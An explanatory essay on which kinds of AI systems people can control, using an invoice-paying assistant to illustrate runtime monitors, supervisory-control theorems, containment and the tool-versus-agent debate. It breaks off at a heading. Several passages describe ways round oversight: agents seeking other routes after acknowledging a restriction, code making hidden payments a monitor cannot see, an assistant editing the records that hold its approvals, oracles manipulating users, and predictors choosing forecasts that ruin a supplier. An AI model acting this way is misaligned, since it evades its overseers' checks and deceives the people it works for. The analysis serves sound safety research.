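# Which AI Systems Can Be Controlled, and Why It Depends on Their Type

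## What does it mean to control an AI system, and which types are compared?

The controllability of an AI system is how reliably people can stop, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs. This became a practical question once companies began to deploy agents, systems in which a language model picks its own next step and carries it out through tools such as email, databases and payment services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) identifies this ability to act as the one important way in which agents differ from earlier generative models.

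That difference leads to a common view that people can control some types of AI system but not others. On this view, a chatbot is controllable, but an autonomous agent may not be. The view is plausible but vague, because writers disagree about what control is and often don't make clear how the types differ.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network by itself. An AI system is the model together with the software, tools, data and permissions around it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards agency, similarly describes an agent system as having at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

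The division matters because the same model can be part of very different systems. For example, a company might want an AI assistant to handle the supplier invoices it receives by email. It could give the model only a text box, into which a clerk pastes each invoice, or it could give the model access to the mailbox, the supplier database and the bank account. The clerk can prevent less in the second system, even though the model is the same.

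Where one draws the boundary of the system also matters. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector. One manager might describe a machine and a person who oversees it, another a single system that includes the person. Both descriptions fit, and the choice affects how the company runs the line. The boundary also matters for a model's standing instructions, which a developer places ahead of whatever the user types. Manheim and Homewood treat these as a control on the whole system, so a user who reaches the model by a route without them has bypassed a control, and it would be wrong to say that none existed.

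### Control, oversight, containment and alignment

The definition of controllability given at the start comes from *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026), which calls for a deployed system to stay "interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable". If the invoice assistant is controllable, the clerk can interrupt it by halting a payment run halfway through, and override it by marking an invoice as disputed, so that the invoice stays unpaid even though the assistant's task is to clear the queue. The clerk can also redirect the assistant to chase missing purchase orders, and constrain it with a rule such as no payment above €5,000 without a signature. Li and colleagues add that the system must remain useful when nobody is intervening in these ways, which rules out the trivial solution of an assistant that does almost nothing.

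The definition also requires control to be persistent and enforceable. A limit that the clerk sets on Monday should still hold on Thursday, several hundred emails later, whether or not the model tends to comply. An agent is not under control in this sense if it acknowledges a restriction and then looks for another route to the same goal, as agents often did in the ControlBench tests.

Alignment means training a model so that it tends to do what people want. Li and colleagues argue that alignment shapes a system's default behaviour, while controllability concerns what people can do when that default is not good enough. This distinction seems right as a definition, even if a well-aligned model would obey a stop signal anyway. In practice the two can be hard to separate, because a stop instruction that reaches the model as text works only if training has taught the model to comply. Cutting off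 the assistant's access to the bank works whether or not the model complies.

Cutting off access is an example of containment, which means limiting what a system can reach, whatever it tries to do. Casper and Mindermann describe sandboxes, closed environments that restrict an agent's access to files and the network. A related tool, the runtime monitor, is trusted software that checks each action the model requests and allows or blocks it.

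Oversight means watching and reviewing what a system does. People often use the word as a synonym for control, and Manheim and Homewood wrote their paper largely to distinguish the two. In their scheme, control operates before or during a system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and management, and it often serves to detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones. An auditor who reads last month's payments is overseeing the invoice assistant. The auditor may find a fraudulent payment and even recover the money, but cannot stop a payment that has already gone out. Software that flags an odd payment before it leaves comes closer to prevention, but someone must still have the power to block the transfer. This is why Manheim and Homewood write that "preventative oversight ultimately requires control".

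They are sceptical of keeping a human in the loop, a popular remedy. If the clerk just ticks a box beside each payment, without the time or information to judge it, the approval is a formality. They want developers to argue, for each risk, that the person can understand what is happening and react before the harm occurs.

### What the standards add

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification that defines control in engineering terms. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. The controller can be a person or another external agent, but not the AI system itself.

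The specification is most useful on the handover, which it calls transfer of control. Even if the stop button works perfectly, the clerk may have to take over partway through a run of forty payments. The clerk then needs to know which have gone out, which are pending and whether the assistant has already written to any suppliers. If finding out takes an hour, that hour is part of the burden of control, along with any side effects, such as a supplier stopping deliveries in the meantime.

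ISO/IEC also separate safety from correct operation. In their example, a credit system that wrongly blocks a loan has failed but is not in an unsafe state. A system can also be unsafe without failing, as when the invoice assistant follows its rules exactly and pays a well-made forgery. A system is in what they call an "out of control state" when it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, and the cause can be as ordinary as a broken connection. The condition about showing state is the weakest. ISO/IEC concede that nobody can fully determine a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so there can always be states that the designers never identified.

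Other fields define control differently. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the car-safety standard ISO 26262 rates controllability by whether a driver can avoid the harm by reacting in time. This definition assumes an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply directly to a car without one. A similar problem arises with an invoice assistant that works through the night, when no one may be watching it.

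Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and drop the idea of control *over* a machine. They define being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A company that could halt its assistant at any moment might still lose control in this sense if no employee remembered how to pay a supplier by hand. This is a good point, but it concerns the company more than the assistant, and the narrower definition is easier to test on a particular system. Chin and colleagues also observe that control comes in degrees and depends on who is supposed to have it, which applies to both definitions.

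*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between passive loss of control, where people delegate decisions until these become too complex or opaque for anyone to intervene, and active loss, where a system's behavior circumvents or opposes oversight.

### Six types of system

A question-answering system returns text or predictions and takes no other action. Older writing calls it a tool AI or an oracle. For example, a clerk might ask it whether an invoice adds up, read the answer, and then take any further steps themselves.

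A retrieval system looks up documents, such as the supplier's contract and last year's invoices, and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. NIST excludes chatbots and retrieval systems from its inquiry into agents unless they are set up to act autonomously. But outsiders may have written the retrieved text, which makes prompt injection possible, where a model treats text in a document or web page as an instruction from its user. For example, the model might follow a line in an invoice that says to use new bank details.

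In a fixed workflow, ordinary code or a plan settled in advance sets the order of steps. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes such workflows as following "predefined code paths", and developers can add programmed checks between steps. For example, a model may read an invoice and match it to an order, but it cannot decide to skip the matching.

A free-running agent has no such path, because its model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides the agent system into a model, a memory, a set of tools, a set of verifiers and an environment. In each round, the agent receives an observation and retrieves relevant information from memory. The model then proposes an action, the verifiers check it, and the tools carry it out. The action changes the environment and the memory, which changes what the model sees in the next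 round. An early mistake about a supplier's identity can therefore affect every later step.

Some people call this free-running agent open-loop because no person is in the loop. The name can be confusing, because a control engineer would call the agent closed-loop. A closed-loop system adjusts to feedback, as an air conditioner does when it responds to the room's temperature. An open-loop system does not adjust to its own output, like a television that responds only to the remote.

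A learned planner is a network that has learned to look ahead and choose among courses of action internally. Nobody wrote its search procedure, and it may not produce a written plan to inspect. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that can affect one another through messages or shared files and services.

These types overlap. "Learned planner" describes how a model computes, and "multi-agent" describes how systems are joined, while the other labels mostly describe what a system may do and who sets the order of its steps. A learned planner could be part of a chatbot or of each of five agents sharing a ledger. The distinction between workflows and agents is also unclear. Anthropic's list of workflows includes a design in which a central model chooses subtasks as it works and assigns them to other models.

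### Four properties, and how the types compare

If a system's type affects how well it can be controlled, it presumably does so through more basic properties. The most obvious is the action space, the set of things a system can do to the world, directly or through its tools. Both the size of this space and the reversibility of its actions matter. Xu points out that actions differ in how reversible they are, from read-only queries to payments.

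State is everything, inside or outside the model, that is carried from one step to the next and can affect later behaviour. This is broader than the ISO/IEC usage, in which a state is a stage of a system's operation. If the assistant changes a supplier's bank details today and reads them back next week, the database entry is part of its state, although it is stored in ordinary company software.

The autonomy horizon is how long, or for how many steps, a system works before a person checks it. Anthropic recommends stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of rounds, which limit the horizon. Even a short horizon is too long if the harm comes sooner. Manheim and Homewood note that control can fail when harm happens faster than people can understand and react.

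Observability is how well an overseer can infer a system's state from what they can see. Manheim and Homewood mention the speedometer, which measures speed better than a driver's senses do. A log of payments makes the invoice assistant partly observable, but it may not show why the model picked one supplier over another.

| Type | How it would handle the invoices | State | Action space | Autonomy horizon | Observability |
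|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering system | Tells a clerk whether the figures add up; the clerk pays | Low: the current conversation | Very small: text for the clerk | One answer | High for the answer, low for the model's workings |
| Retrieval system | Looks up the contract and past invoices, then advises the clerk | Medium: adds a document store that others can change | Very small: searches and text | One answer | High for the answer and its documents, low for the model's workings |
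| Fixed workflow | Code extracts the amount, a model matches it to an order, code queues the payment | Medium: a record for each invoice | Small, but includes payments | One invoice or one batch | High: each step happens at a known place |
| Free-running agent | Reads the mailbox, writes to suppliers, edits records and pays, in whatever order the model chooses | High: a growing history and every record it has changed | Large | Possibly hundreds of steps | Medium: actions leave a log, reasons show only in part |
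| Learned planner | A trained network chooses which invoices to pay on which days | Medium or high, much of it inside the network | Depends on its connections; here, payment dates | Depends on its use; here, a month's schedule | Low: choices are visible, the planning is not |
| Multi-agent system | One agent reads mail, another checks orders, a third pays; all share a ledger | Very high: every agent's history, plus messages and the ledger | Large: all the agents' tools in combination | Long, since agents can set one another to work | Low to medium: single logs are readable, joint effects are hard to trace |

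These are rough judgements about a typical build of each type, and a careful engineer could change many of them. For example, an agent that may only draft emails has a smaller action space than a workflow that pays automatically. State, action space and horizon also tend to grow together from the question-answering system to the free-running agent, so it is hard to tell which of them makes a system difficult to control. The fixed workflow is a useful comparison because it moves real money but stays short and readable, which helps separate the danger of taking actions from the danger of letting the system choose them freely.

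### The claim and its main rival

The claim is that a system's type largely determines whether people can control it, because type determines how much state the system keeps, what it can do, how long it runs without human checks, and how much of its workings people can see.

The main competing view is that capability and training matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leans this way. It considers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require substantially greater capabilities, used in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight, and the risk rises if the systems are misaligned. If this view is right, a less capable agent with a bank account might be easier to control than a highly capable question-answering system whose advice a clerk always follows.

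NIST combined both ideas in a single question about how security risks vary with model capability, scaffolding software, tool use and other factors. Schemes that grade systems by their level of autonomy don't match either side of the dispute and don't settle it. The invoice assistant allows a cleaner comparison. The company could keep the permissions as they are and replace the model with a stronger or differently trained one, or keep the model and change the permissions. If type matters more, changing the permissions should have the larger effect on what the clerk can still stop.

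## What do mathematics and computer science say about which systems can be controlled?

Comparing the effect of permissions with that of the model only makes sense if people can control advanced AI systems at all. Some computer scientists doubt that they can, citing theorems about what algorithms can and can't determine. Control engineers and security researchers have other theorems that give exact conditions under which control succeeds. The two sets of theorems are compatible because they set different requirements for the controller.

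### The case for impossibility

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1953. His theorem says that if some programs show a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it shows that behaviour. The theorem applies to what a program computes, not how its code looks, so it is still possible to check whether a program is longer than a hundred lines.

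*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. The proof assumes that there is a perfect harm checker, which takes a program and its input and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people. It then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary calculation in isolation and does something harmful when the calculation finishes. An invoice assistant built this way might run a calculation and then send the company's money to a fraudster. Because the harm happens if and only if the calculation finishes, a checker that always got such cases right would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

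To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the best human minds, must be able to run any program, and that its input is the state of the world. Containing it would then require a correct answer for every program. They conclude that no single algorithm can do this, and that people can at best hope for a small but nonzero error rate.

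Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that works for every program, but it still allows proofs about a particular program or a restricted class of programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is easy to predict. It also compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

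Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER answer that engineers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but few people conclude from this that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle.

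CSER are right about the logic, but the assumption they resist for superintelligence already holds for many ordinary agents, simply because they can write and run code. Such an agent can run more or less any program that fits within its memory and time limit.

Alfonseca and colleagues' own example also shows that a problem no algorithm can solve in general can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a simple abstract machine that writes the most symbols possible for a machine of its size before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general, and in 2021 about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

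The impossibility result also depends on how containment is defined. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The impossibility comes from requiring both. A cautious checker that rejects every program it can't certify would never let a harmful one through, but it would also reject many harmless ones. This reduces usefulness, which Li and colleagues made part of their definition of controllability. The loss may be close to nothing for a fixed workflow of twenty lines, but it could be very large for an agent that writes and runs its own code.

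Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, defends a broader claim, that people can't fully control advanced AI. He concentrates on what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would also handle the easier cases. Even if nobody can control such a system, people may still be able to control an invoice assistant, and Yampolskiy doesn't claim otherwise. He calls a static tic-tac-toe program fully controllable, considers deterministic systems much easier to control, and leaves the cases in between to future work. He ranks systems mainly by capability, from narrow AI to superintelligence.

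Yampolskiy thinks the easier cases offer little comfort because he expects technology to reach the hardest case eventually, and he worries that people will get only one chance at it. He also thinks that a partly safe system is not safe when the stakes are existential, and that limits on what a system can do are at best temporary. These worries are serious, but they are forecasts and judgements about acceptable risk, not theorems. Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. That may be true for superintelligence, but such proofs exist for particular systems and particular rules.

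### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor only has to recognise the assistant's attempt to pay a fraudster and block it. This avoids the halting problem because the monitor doesn't have to predict whether the assistant will ever make such an attempt.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules this kind of monitor can enforce. His monitor watches the steps of a single run and halts the system just before a step that would break the rule. It can't analyse the program's code, foresee later steps or compare the run with other possible runs.

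Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are, informally, rules that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a set P of permitted runs is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P. This is because the monitor observes only one run, so whether a run is permitted must depend on that run alone. The monitor also can't observe future steps, so it can't allow a violation on the chance that later steps will make up for it. And to reject a bad run at all, it must do so after finitely many steps.

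"No payment without approval" is a safety property, because a payment made too early breaks the rule permanently. "The assistant eventually pays every approved invoice" is not a safety property, because however long an invoice has been waiting, the assistant might still pay it. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce, in which a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except delivering, but cannot stop the seller from doing nothing. In terms of Li and colleagues' definition, such a monitor is good at interrupting and constraining a system, but much less useful for redirecting it.

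Secrecy falls outside the class. Researchers at SRI, a Californian research institute, developed its standard formal version, noninterference. One part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can affect the outputs that the other part later sees. Suppose the invoice assistant reads a confidential quote from supplier A and then offers supplier B €9,000. Whether this leaks A's quote depends on what the assistant would have offered if the quote had been different. If it would have offered €9,000 whatever A had quoted, B has learned nothing about the quote. The log of the actual run is the same either way, so a monitor can't detect a leak from that log alone.

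A monitor can even create a leak. If the assistant picks its offers at random, they reveal nothing about A. But if a monitor blocks low offers whenever A's quote is high, supplier B can infer from a low offer that A's quote wasn't high. This never happens with safety properties, because removing some of the possible runs can't make the remaining ones unsafe.

Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule that *is* a safety property. In Schneider's example, the rule forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read a file" and "has read a file", and it blocks every message in the second. The rule also blocks many harmless messages. For example, an invoice assistant couldn't write to any supplier after opening its first contract.

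A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can track the time but can't stop it from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact condition for enforceability by separating the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule if every violation happens at an action it can block, and if an algorithm can always tell whether the history so far complies.

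A monitor could enforce "no payment within three days of a change of bank details" because it can hold the payment back. It couldn't enforce "answer every supplier within three days", because that rule is broken when the three days pass without an answer, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. One advantage of simple rules, besides being easy to read, is that an algorithm can check in advance whether they are enforceable. Basin and colleagues showed this for rules that can be described by a finite automaton, which is a diagram with finitely many states and labelled moves between them. They also proved that no general algorithm exists for automata that have an unlimited stack of memory as well.

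### An exact test for control

Control engineers had drawn the same distinction more than two decades earlier, with factories and communication networks in mind. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor can disable some events, such as the start of a job, but not others, such as a machine breaking down.

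Let L be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, including unfinished ones, and let K be the part of L that the rule permits. Write Σu for the set of uncontrollable events and prefix(K) for the set of all beginnings of sequences in K. Then K is controllable if

prefix(K)Σu ∩ L ⊆ prefix(K).

In words, take any history that is still within the rule and add any uncontrollable event that could come next. The longer history must be within the rule too. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can hold the system to exactly K if K passes this test, and that no supervisor can if K fails it. (K must also contain at least one sequence, along with every beginning of each of its sequences.)

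When a rule fails, the best substitute is the largest controllable part of K, which always exists, is unique, and restricts the system no more than necessary. For finite automata, an algorithm can find this part in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states. The part is sometimes empty, in which case the rule can be kept only by leaving the system switched off.

### The invoice assistant as an automaton

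For example, the rule "no payment without approval" can be applied to a single invoice with two events, *approve* and *pay*. The clerk decides whether to approve, and the monitor can't prevent approval, so *approve* is uncontrollable. The assistant pays by calling a separate payment tool, and the monitor can block that call, so *pay* is controllable. Since the assistant might try anything, L contains every possible sequence of the two events. K contains the sequences in which no *pay* comes before the first *approve*.

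| State | The clerk approves | The assistant requests payment |
|---|---|---|
| Not approved (start) | Move to "approved" | Block |
| Approved | No change | Allow |

The only uncontrollable event is *approve*, so the rule passes the test if adding *approve* to any history in K gives another history in K. It does, because an extra approval can't put a payment ahead of the first approval. The monitor in the table therefore enforces the rule. A company with forty open invoices can run forty copies of this monitor. A single automaton that did the same job would need 2⁴⁰ states, more than a trillion.

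The proof doesn't depend on the model, because L already includes every sequence of calls that any model could make. The company could install a far more capable model and the monitor would still enforce the rule. Unapproved payments also remain impossible however long the run lasts.

Now suppose the assistant also has a tool that runs code, and the code can reach the bank. This adds the event *run code*, which the monitor can see and block, and the event *hidden payment*, a payment made inside the code, which the monitor can neither see nor block. The company wants the assistant to run code before approval, for example to add up the figures, so K has to permit *run code* at the start. But L also contains *run code* followed by *hidden payment*, which K forbids. The rule therefore fails the test, because an uncontrollable event leads out of K.

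A cleverer monitor in the same position wouldn't help. The best substitute rule is to block all code until the clerk has approved the invoice. With forty invoices, the monitor must keep blocking code until the clerk has approved all forty, because the code might pay any of them. If the code can also pay people who never sent an invoice, the monitor has to block it permanently. The company could instead inspect the code before running it, but Rice's theorem implies that no inspection method can correctly judge every possible program. The inspector would have to reject a lot of harmless code or let some harmful code through.

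Changing the system is usually better than changing the monitor. If the code runs in a sandbox with no route to the bank, *hidden payment* drops out of L and the original rule passes again, because every payment now goes through a call that the monitor can block. The model is as capable as before, and *run code* still looks the same to the monitor. Some recent proofs about language-model agents rest on the same idea.

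Some sensible-sounding rules also fail the test because they take effect too late. Suppose the company wants no money to leave its account after the clerk has disputed an invoice, but the bank settles payments the day after it receives the order. The clerk may dispute the invoice before the payment settles, and the monitor cannot stop either event. The largest controllable part of this rule allows no payment orders, since a dispute could follow any of them. The company would need a different rule or a bank that lets it recall payments.

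### When the supervisor sees only part of what happens

The test assumes that the supervisor sees every event. For supervisors that see only some, Ramadge and Wonham add an observability condition. If two histories look the same to the supervisor, the rule must not permit a next event after one and forbid the same event after the other. A supervisor with a partial view can hold the system to exactly K only if K is both controllable and observable.

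The invoice assistant can fail this condition too. Suppose the rule is to pay each invoice only once, the clerk has approved an invoice, and the code can still reach the bank. The monitor receives the same two events, *approve* and *run code*, whether or not the code has made the payment. If the assistant then calls the payment tool, the monitor cannot distinguish a first payment from a second one.

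A partial view also makes good supervisors harder to find. When a rule can't be enforced, there may no longer be a single best substitute, and finding a supervisor becomes computationally intractable in general. Designers can settle for a more cautious rule, but it restricts the system more. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, two vehicles share a one-way track of four sections, and the supervisor doesn't detect every movement. To rule out a collision, it holds the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered the last section.

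A controller that sees everything can still fail if it has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, expressed this in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. Suppose that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then a controller that faces D disturbances with R responses can't bring the number of possible outcomes below D/R. A clerk with three possible responses to twelve kinds of problem will end up with at least four different outcomes. This limit largely doesn't apply to a stop button, because stopping leads to much the same outcome whatever the problem was, even if the clerk then has to sort out a half-finished payment run. Steering a system towards a good result therefore takes more responses than stopping it.

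### What the theorems take for granted

The guarantees depend on the list of events being complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the monitor's definition of sending has to include them all. Likewise, the assistant might make a payment by emailing the bank, or redirect the next approved payment by changing a supplier's bank details. The automaton above would detect neither. A more capable model is more likely to find a route that the designers overlooked, so the monitor works for any model only if L contains everything the system can do.

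Schneider also requires that the system can't change the monitor's state or rules. If the company records approvals in the supplier database and the assistant can edit that database, the assistant can approve its own invoices, and the two-state monitor won't stop them even though it follows its table correctly.

Someone also has to write the rule. Ramadge and Wonham take K as given and say that they haven't addressed where it comes from. "No payment without approval" is easy to express in terms of events, but "don't damage our relationship with suppliers" is not. Neither is "don't harm people", the rule that Alfonseca and colleagues had in mind, which they assume someone can state precisely in a programming language. For most of what people want from an AI system, writing the rule may be a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

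The model has no short list of meaningful internal events to work with. In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) say that engineers still lack a theoretical foundation for designing generative models and can guarantee their behaviour only to a limited extent. They argue that retraining can't fully solve this because a model's proper behaviour depends on circumstances nobody can list in advance. They propose treating the model as a set of nested dynamical systems and correcting it by feedback while it runs. These systems range from the passing of information between words to the model's exchanges with the outside world.

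They point to control engineers, who never had a complete analysis of a jet engine but could measure a few important quantities and correct them as the engine ran. The comparison is encouraging, but those engineers knew which quantities mattered, such as speed and temperature, while people are still working out what to measure in a language model. For now, the exact results apply most directly where the model's output becomes a tool call.

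Even at that boundary, the automaton checks only that the clerk has approved the payment. If the assistant writes a misleading summary of an invoice and the clerk believes it, the approval is genuine, and the monitor lets the payment go to the wrong person because every event is in the permitted order.

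## Are systems that only answer questions easier to control than agents?

A question-answering system that advises a payments clerk can cause a wrong payment only by misleading the clerk, because nothing happens until the clerk acts on its answer. This makes the system easy to stop and contain, but it is safe only if people can still reject bad answers and companies keep it limited to answering questions.

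### Tools, oracles and services

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) made an early case for systems that only answer questions. He criticized the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for ignoring the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide.

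Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that very advanced AI could too. Programmers would only have to leave out the instruction to carry out the action. He saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone, because neither of its two steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world.

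Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that the summarising step hides much of the difficulty. Suppose a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that it predicts will cure cancer. Nobody could check all the reasoning, so the designers would need a rule for choosing which explanation the tool gives. Two possible rules both select explanations by their effect on the user. Choosing the explanation that leads to the best outcome might mean choosing a false one. Choosing the explanation that leaves the user with accurate expectations might favour a discouraging forecast, because a user who gives up makes it come true.

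This reply doesn't apply to Google Maps, which fills in a fixed display, but it fits today's chatbots better because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. That training rewards explanations for their effect on a reader, even though the finished system only returns text.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a more guarded case for oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box*, also from 2012, concluding that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Karnofsky objected that they treated an oracle as an "agent trapped in a box" with its own drive, whereas his tool had no drive to contain.

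Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists further problems with oracles from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As an oracle learns more about the world, its notion of staying inside the box could change. It might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make questions easier to answer. People could also misuse an oracle that worked perfectly. Of these problems, only misuse would remain if the oracle had no goal of its own.

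Eric Drexler proposed a third design in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that general ability could come from many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. For example, one service might read invoices and another compare them with contracts. Services may act, so their safety comes from tight limits on which actions they can take and how long they can act on their own. Drexler didn't deny that people would also build agents. The essay *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents "is assumed, not debated". The essay accepts that people could use tools as parts of dangerous agents, but points out that almost any progress in AI carries this risk.

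### Why tools become agents

Gwern mainly argues that tools will lose out to agents, for two reasons. The first is economic. When engineers speed up one step of a process, the slowest remaining step limits the gain. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Similarly, if a model needs 10 seconds for an invoice and a clerk needs 50 seconds to check its answer, making the model instant would save a sixth of the total time, while removing the clerk would save five sixths.

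The clerk's checks also lose value as the model improves. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to compute. Gwern adds a short proof that agents never perform worse than tools. An agent can decline to act, so it can match any tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. It also covers only performance, and a company might accept a slower system in return for more control.

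*Tools want to become agents* argues that if a company asks a capable tool for the best plan, the best plan may be to let the tool act, because it may be the company's most useful resource. A clerk who asks how to clear a backlog of invoices could get the honest and accurate answer that the company should connect the system to the bank.

The prediction that companies would move from tools to agents for commercial reasons has largely come true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes this to what users want and what makes business sense. The website accompanies a book that warns against superintelligence, so this is an advocate's account, but NIST's inquiry into agent security is also evidence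 that companies have moved beyond tools.

Chatbots have changed too. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built one to resemble ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with web search, file upload and code completion. Under a strict definition, a system that sends a search query already takes an action.

The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models learned much of what they can do by predicting existing text, without acting on anything. But people with goals wrote most of that text, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Such a model can supply the next step of a plan, and a short program can carry out that step and prompt the model for another. "Question-answering" therefore describes how a company has deployed a model, and the company can change the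 deployment without retraining the model.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system that never misleads anyone can change the world through its answers. Gwern's example is Waze, a navigation app. It only gives directions, but so many drivers follow them that they alter the traffic. This can make driving in an area worse, because Waze gives each driver the route that is best for that driver alone.

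Forecasts can have the same kind of effect. Suppose a widely read system forecasts whether a struggling supplier will go bankrupt. If it publishes a probability below 50%, customers stay and the true probability is 10%. If it publishes 50% or more, they leave and the true probability is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would therefore both be correct. An honest system could publish either, and its choice would largely decide whether the supplier survives.

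Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, express the requirement on such a forecast as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q is the system's own estimate, Q̃ is the forecast it publishes, y is the event and x is the background information. The "do" means someone sets the published forecast to q and its effects follow. The published forecast must match the system's own estimate once that estimate accounts for the effects of publication. In the example, 10% and 99% both meet this condition. Sometimes no forecast does, for example when any warning of a late payment makes the clerk pay on time and any reassurance makes the clerk forget.

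The choice becomes dangerous if developers train the system on how its published forecasts turn out. If they score by squared error, the 10% forecast has an expected error of 0.09 and the 99% forecast has one of about 0.01. Training would favour the forecast that ruins the supplier, because ruin is easier to predict. This is an example of Bostrom's worry about oracles that make their own questions easier.

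### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI in 2025 to avoid such pressures. It combines a model of the world, which generates theories to explain data, with a part that answers questions with probabilities. They want it to help scientists, check the actions of untrusted agents, and support safer research on more advanced AI.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence. They aim to limit the first two while increasing the third. Karnofsky's proposal removed affordances and assumed that goals wouldn't arise. The Scientist AI is more ambitious because its training is supposed to keep goals from forming.

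Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training creates hidden goals in two ways. Models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and then learn to produce answers that people approve of. They propose changing both the training data and the training objective.

The training data must separate claims from facts. If a supplier writes that its bank details have changed, the data should record something like "a sender using this address claimed on 3 March that the details had changed". The system must then estimate the probability that the claim is true, along with other explanations, such as fraud. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. The 2026 paper sets this requirement but doesn't provide an algorithm for sorting the data.

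The objective rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data. Developers may add later observations to a future training run as ordinary data, but they must not reward the predictor, or choose between saved versions of it, based on what its answers caused. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance.

The 2025 proposal also included asking for forecasts about an imagined world in which the system didn't exist or had no influence. One objection is that people act on forecasts, so a forecast that ignores its own influence may turn out wrong. The 2026 version addresses this by predicting the effects of publication. If several forecasts are each consistent with the effects of publishing them, separate code chooses among them using criteria that people can audit. In the bankruptcy example, a written rule would determine whether to publish 10% or 99%.

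### The safety theorem, step by step

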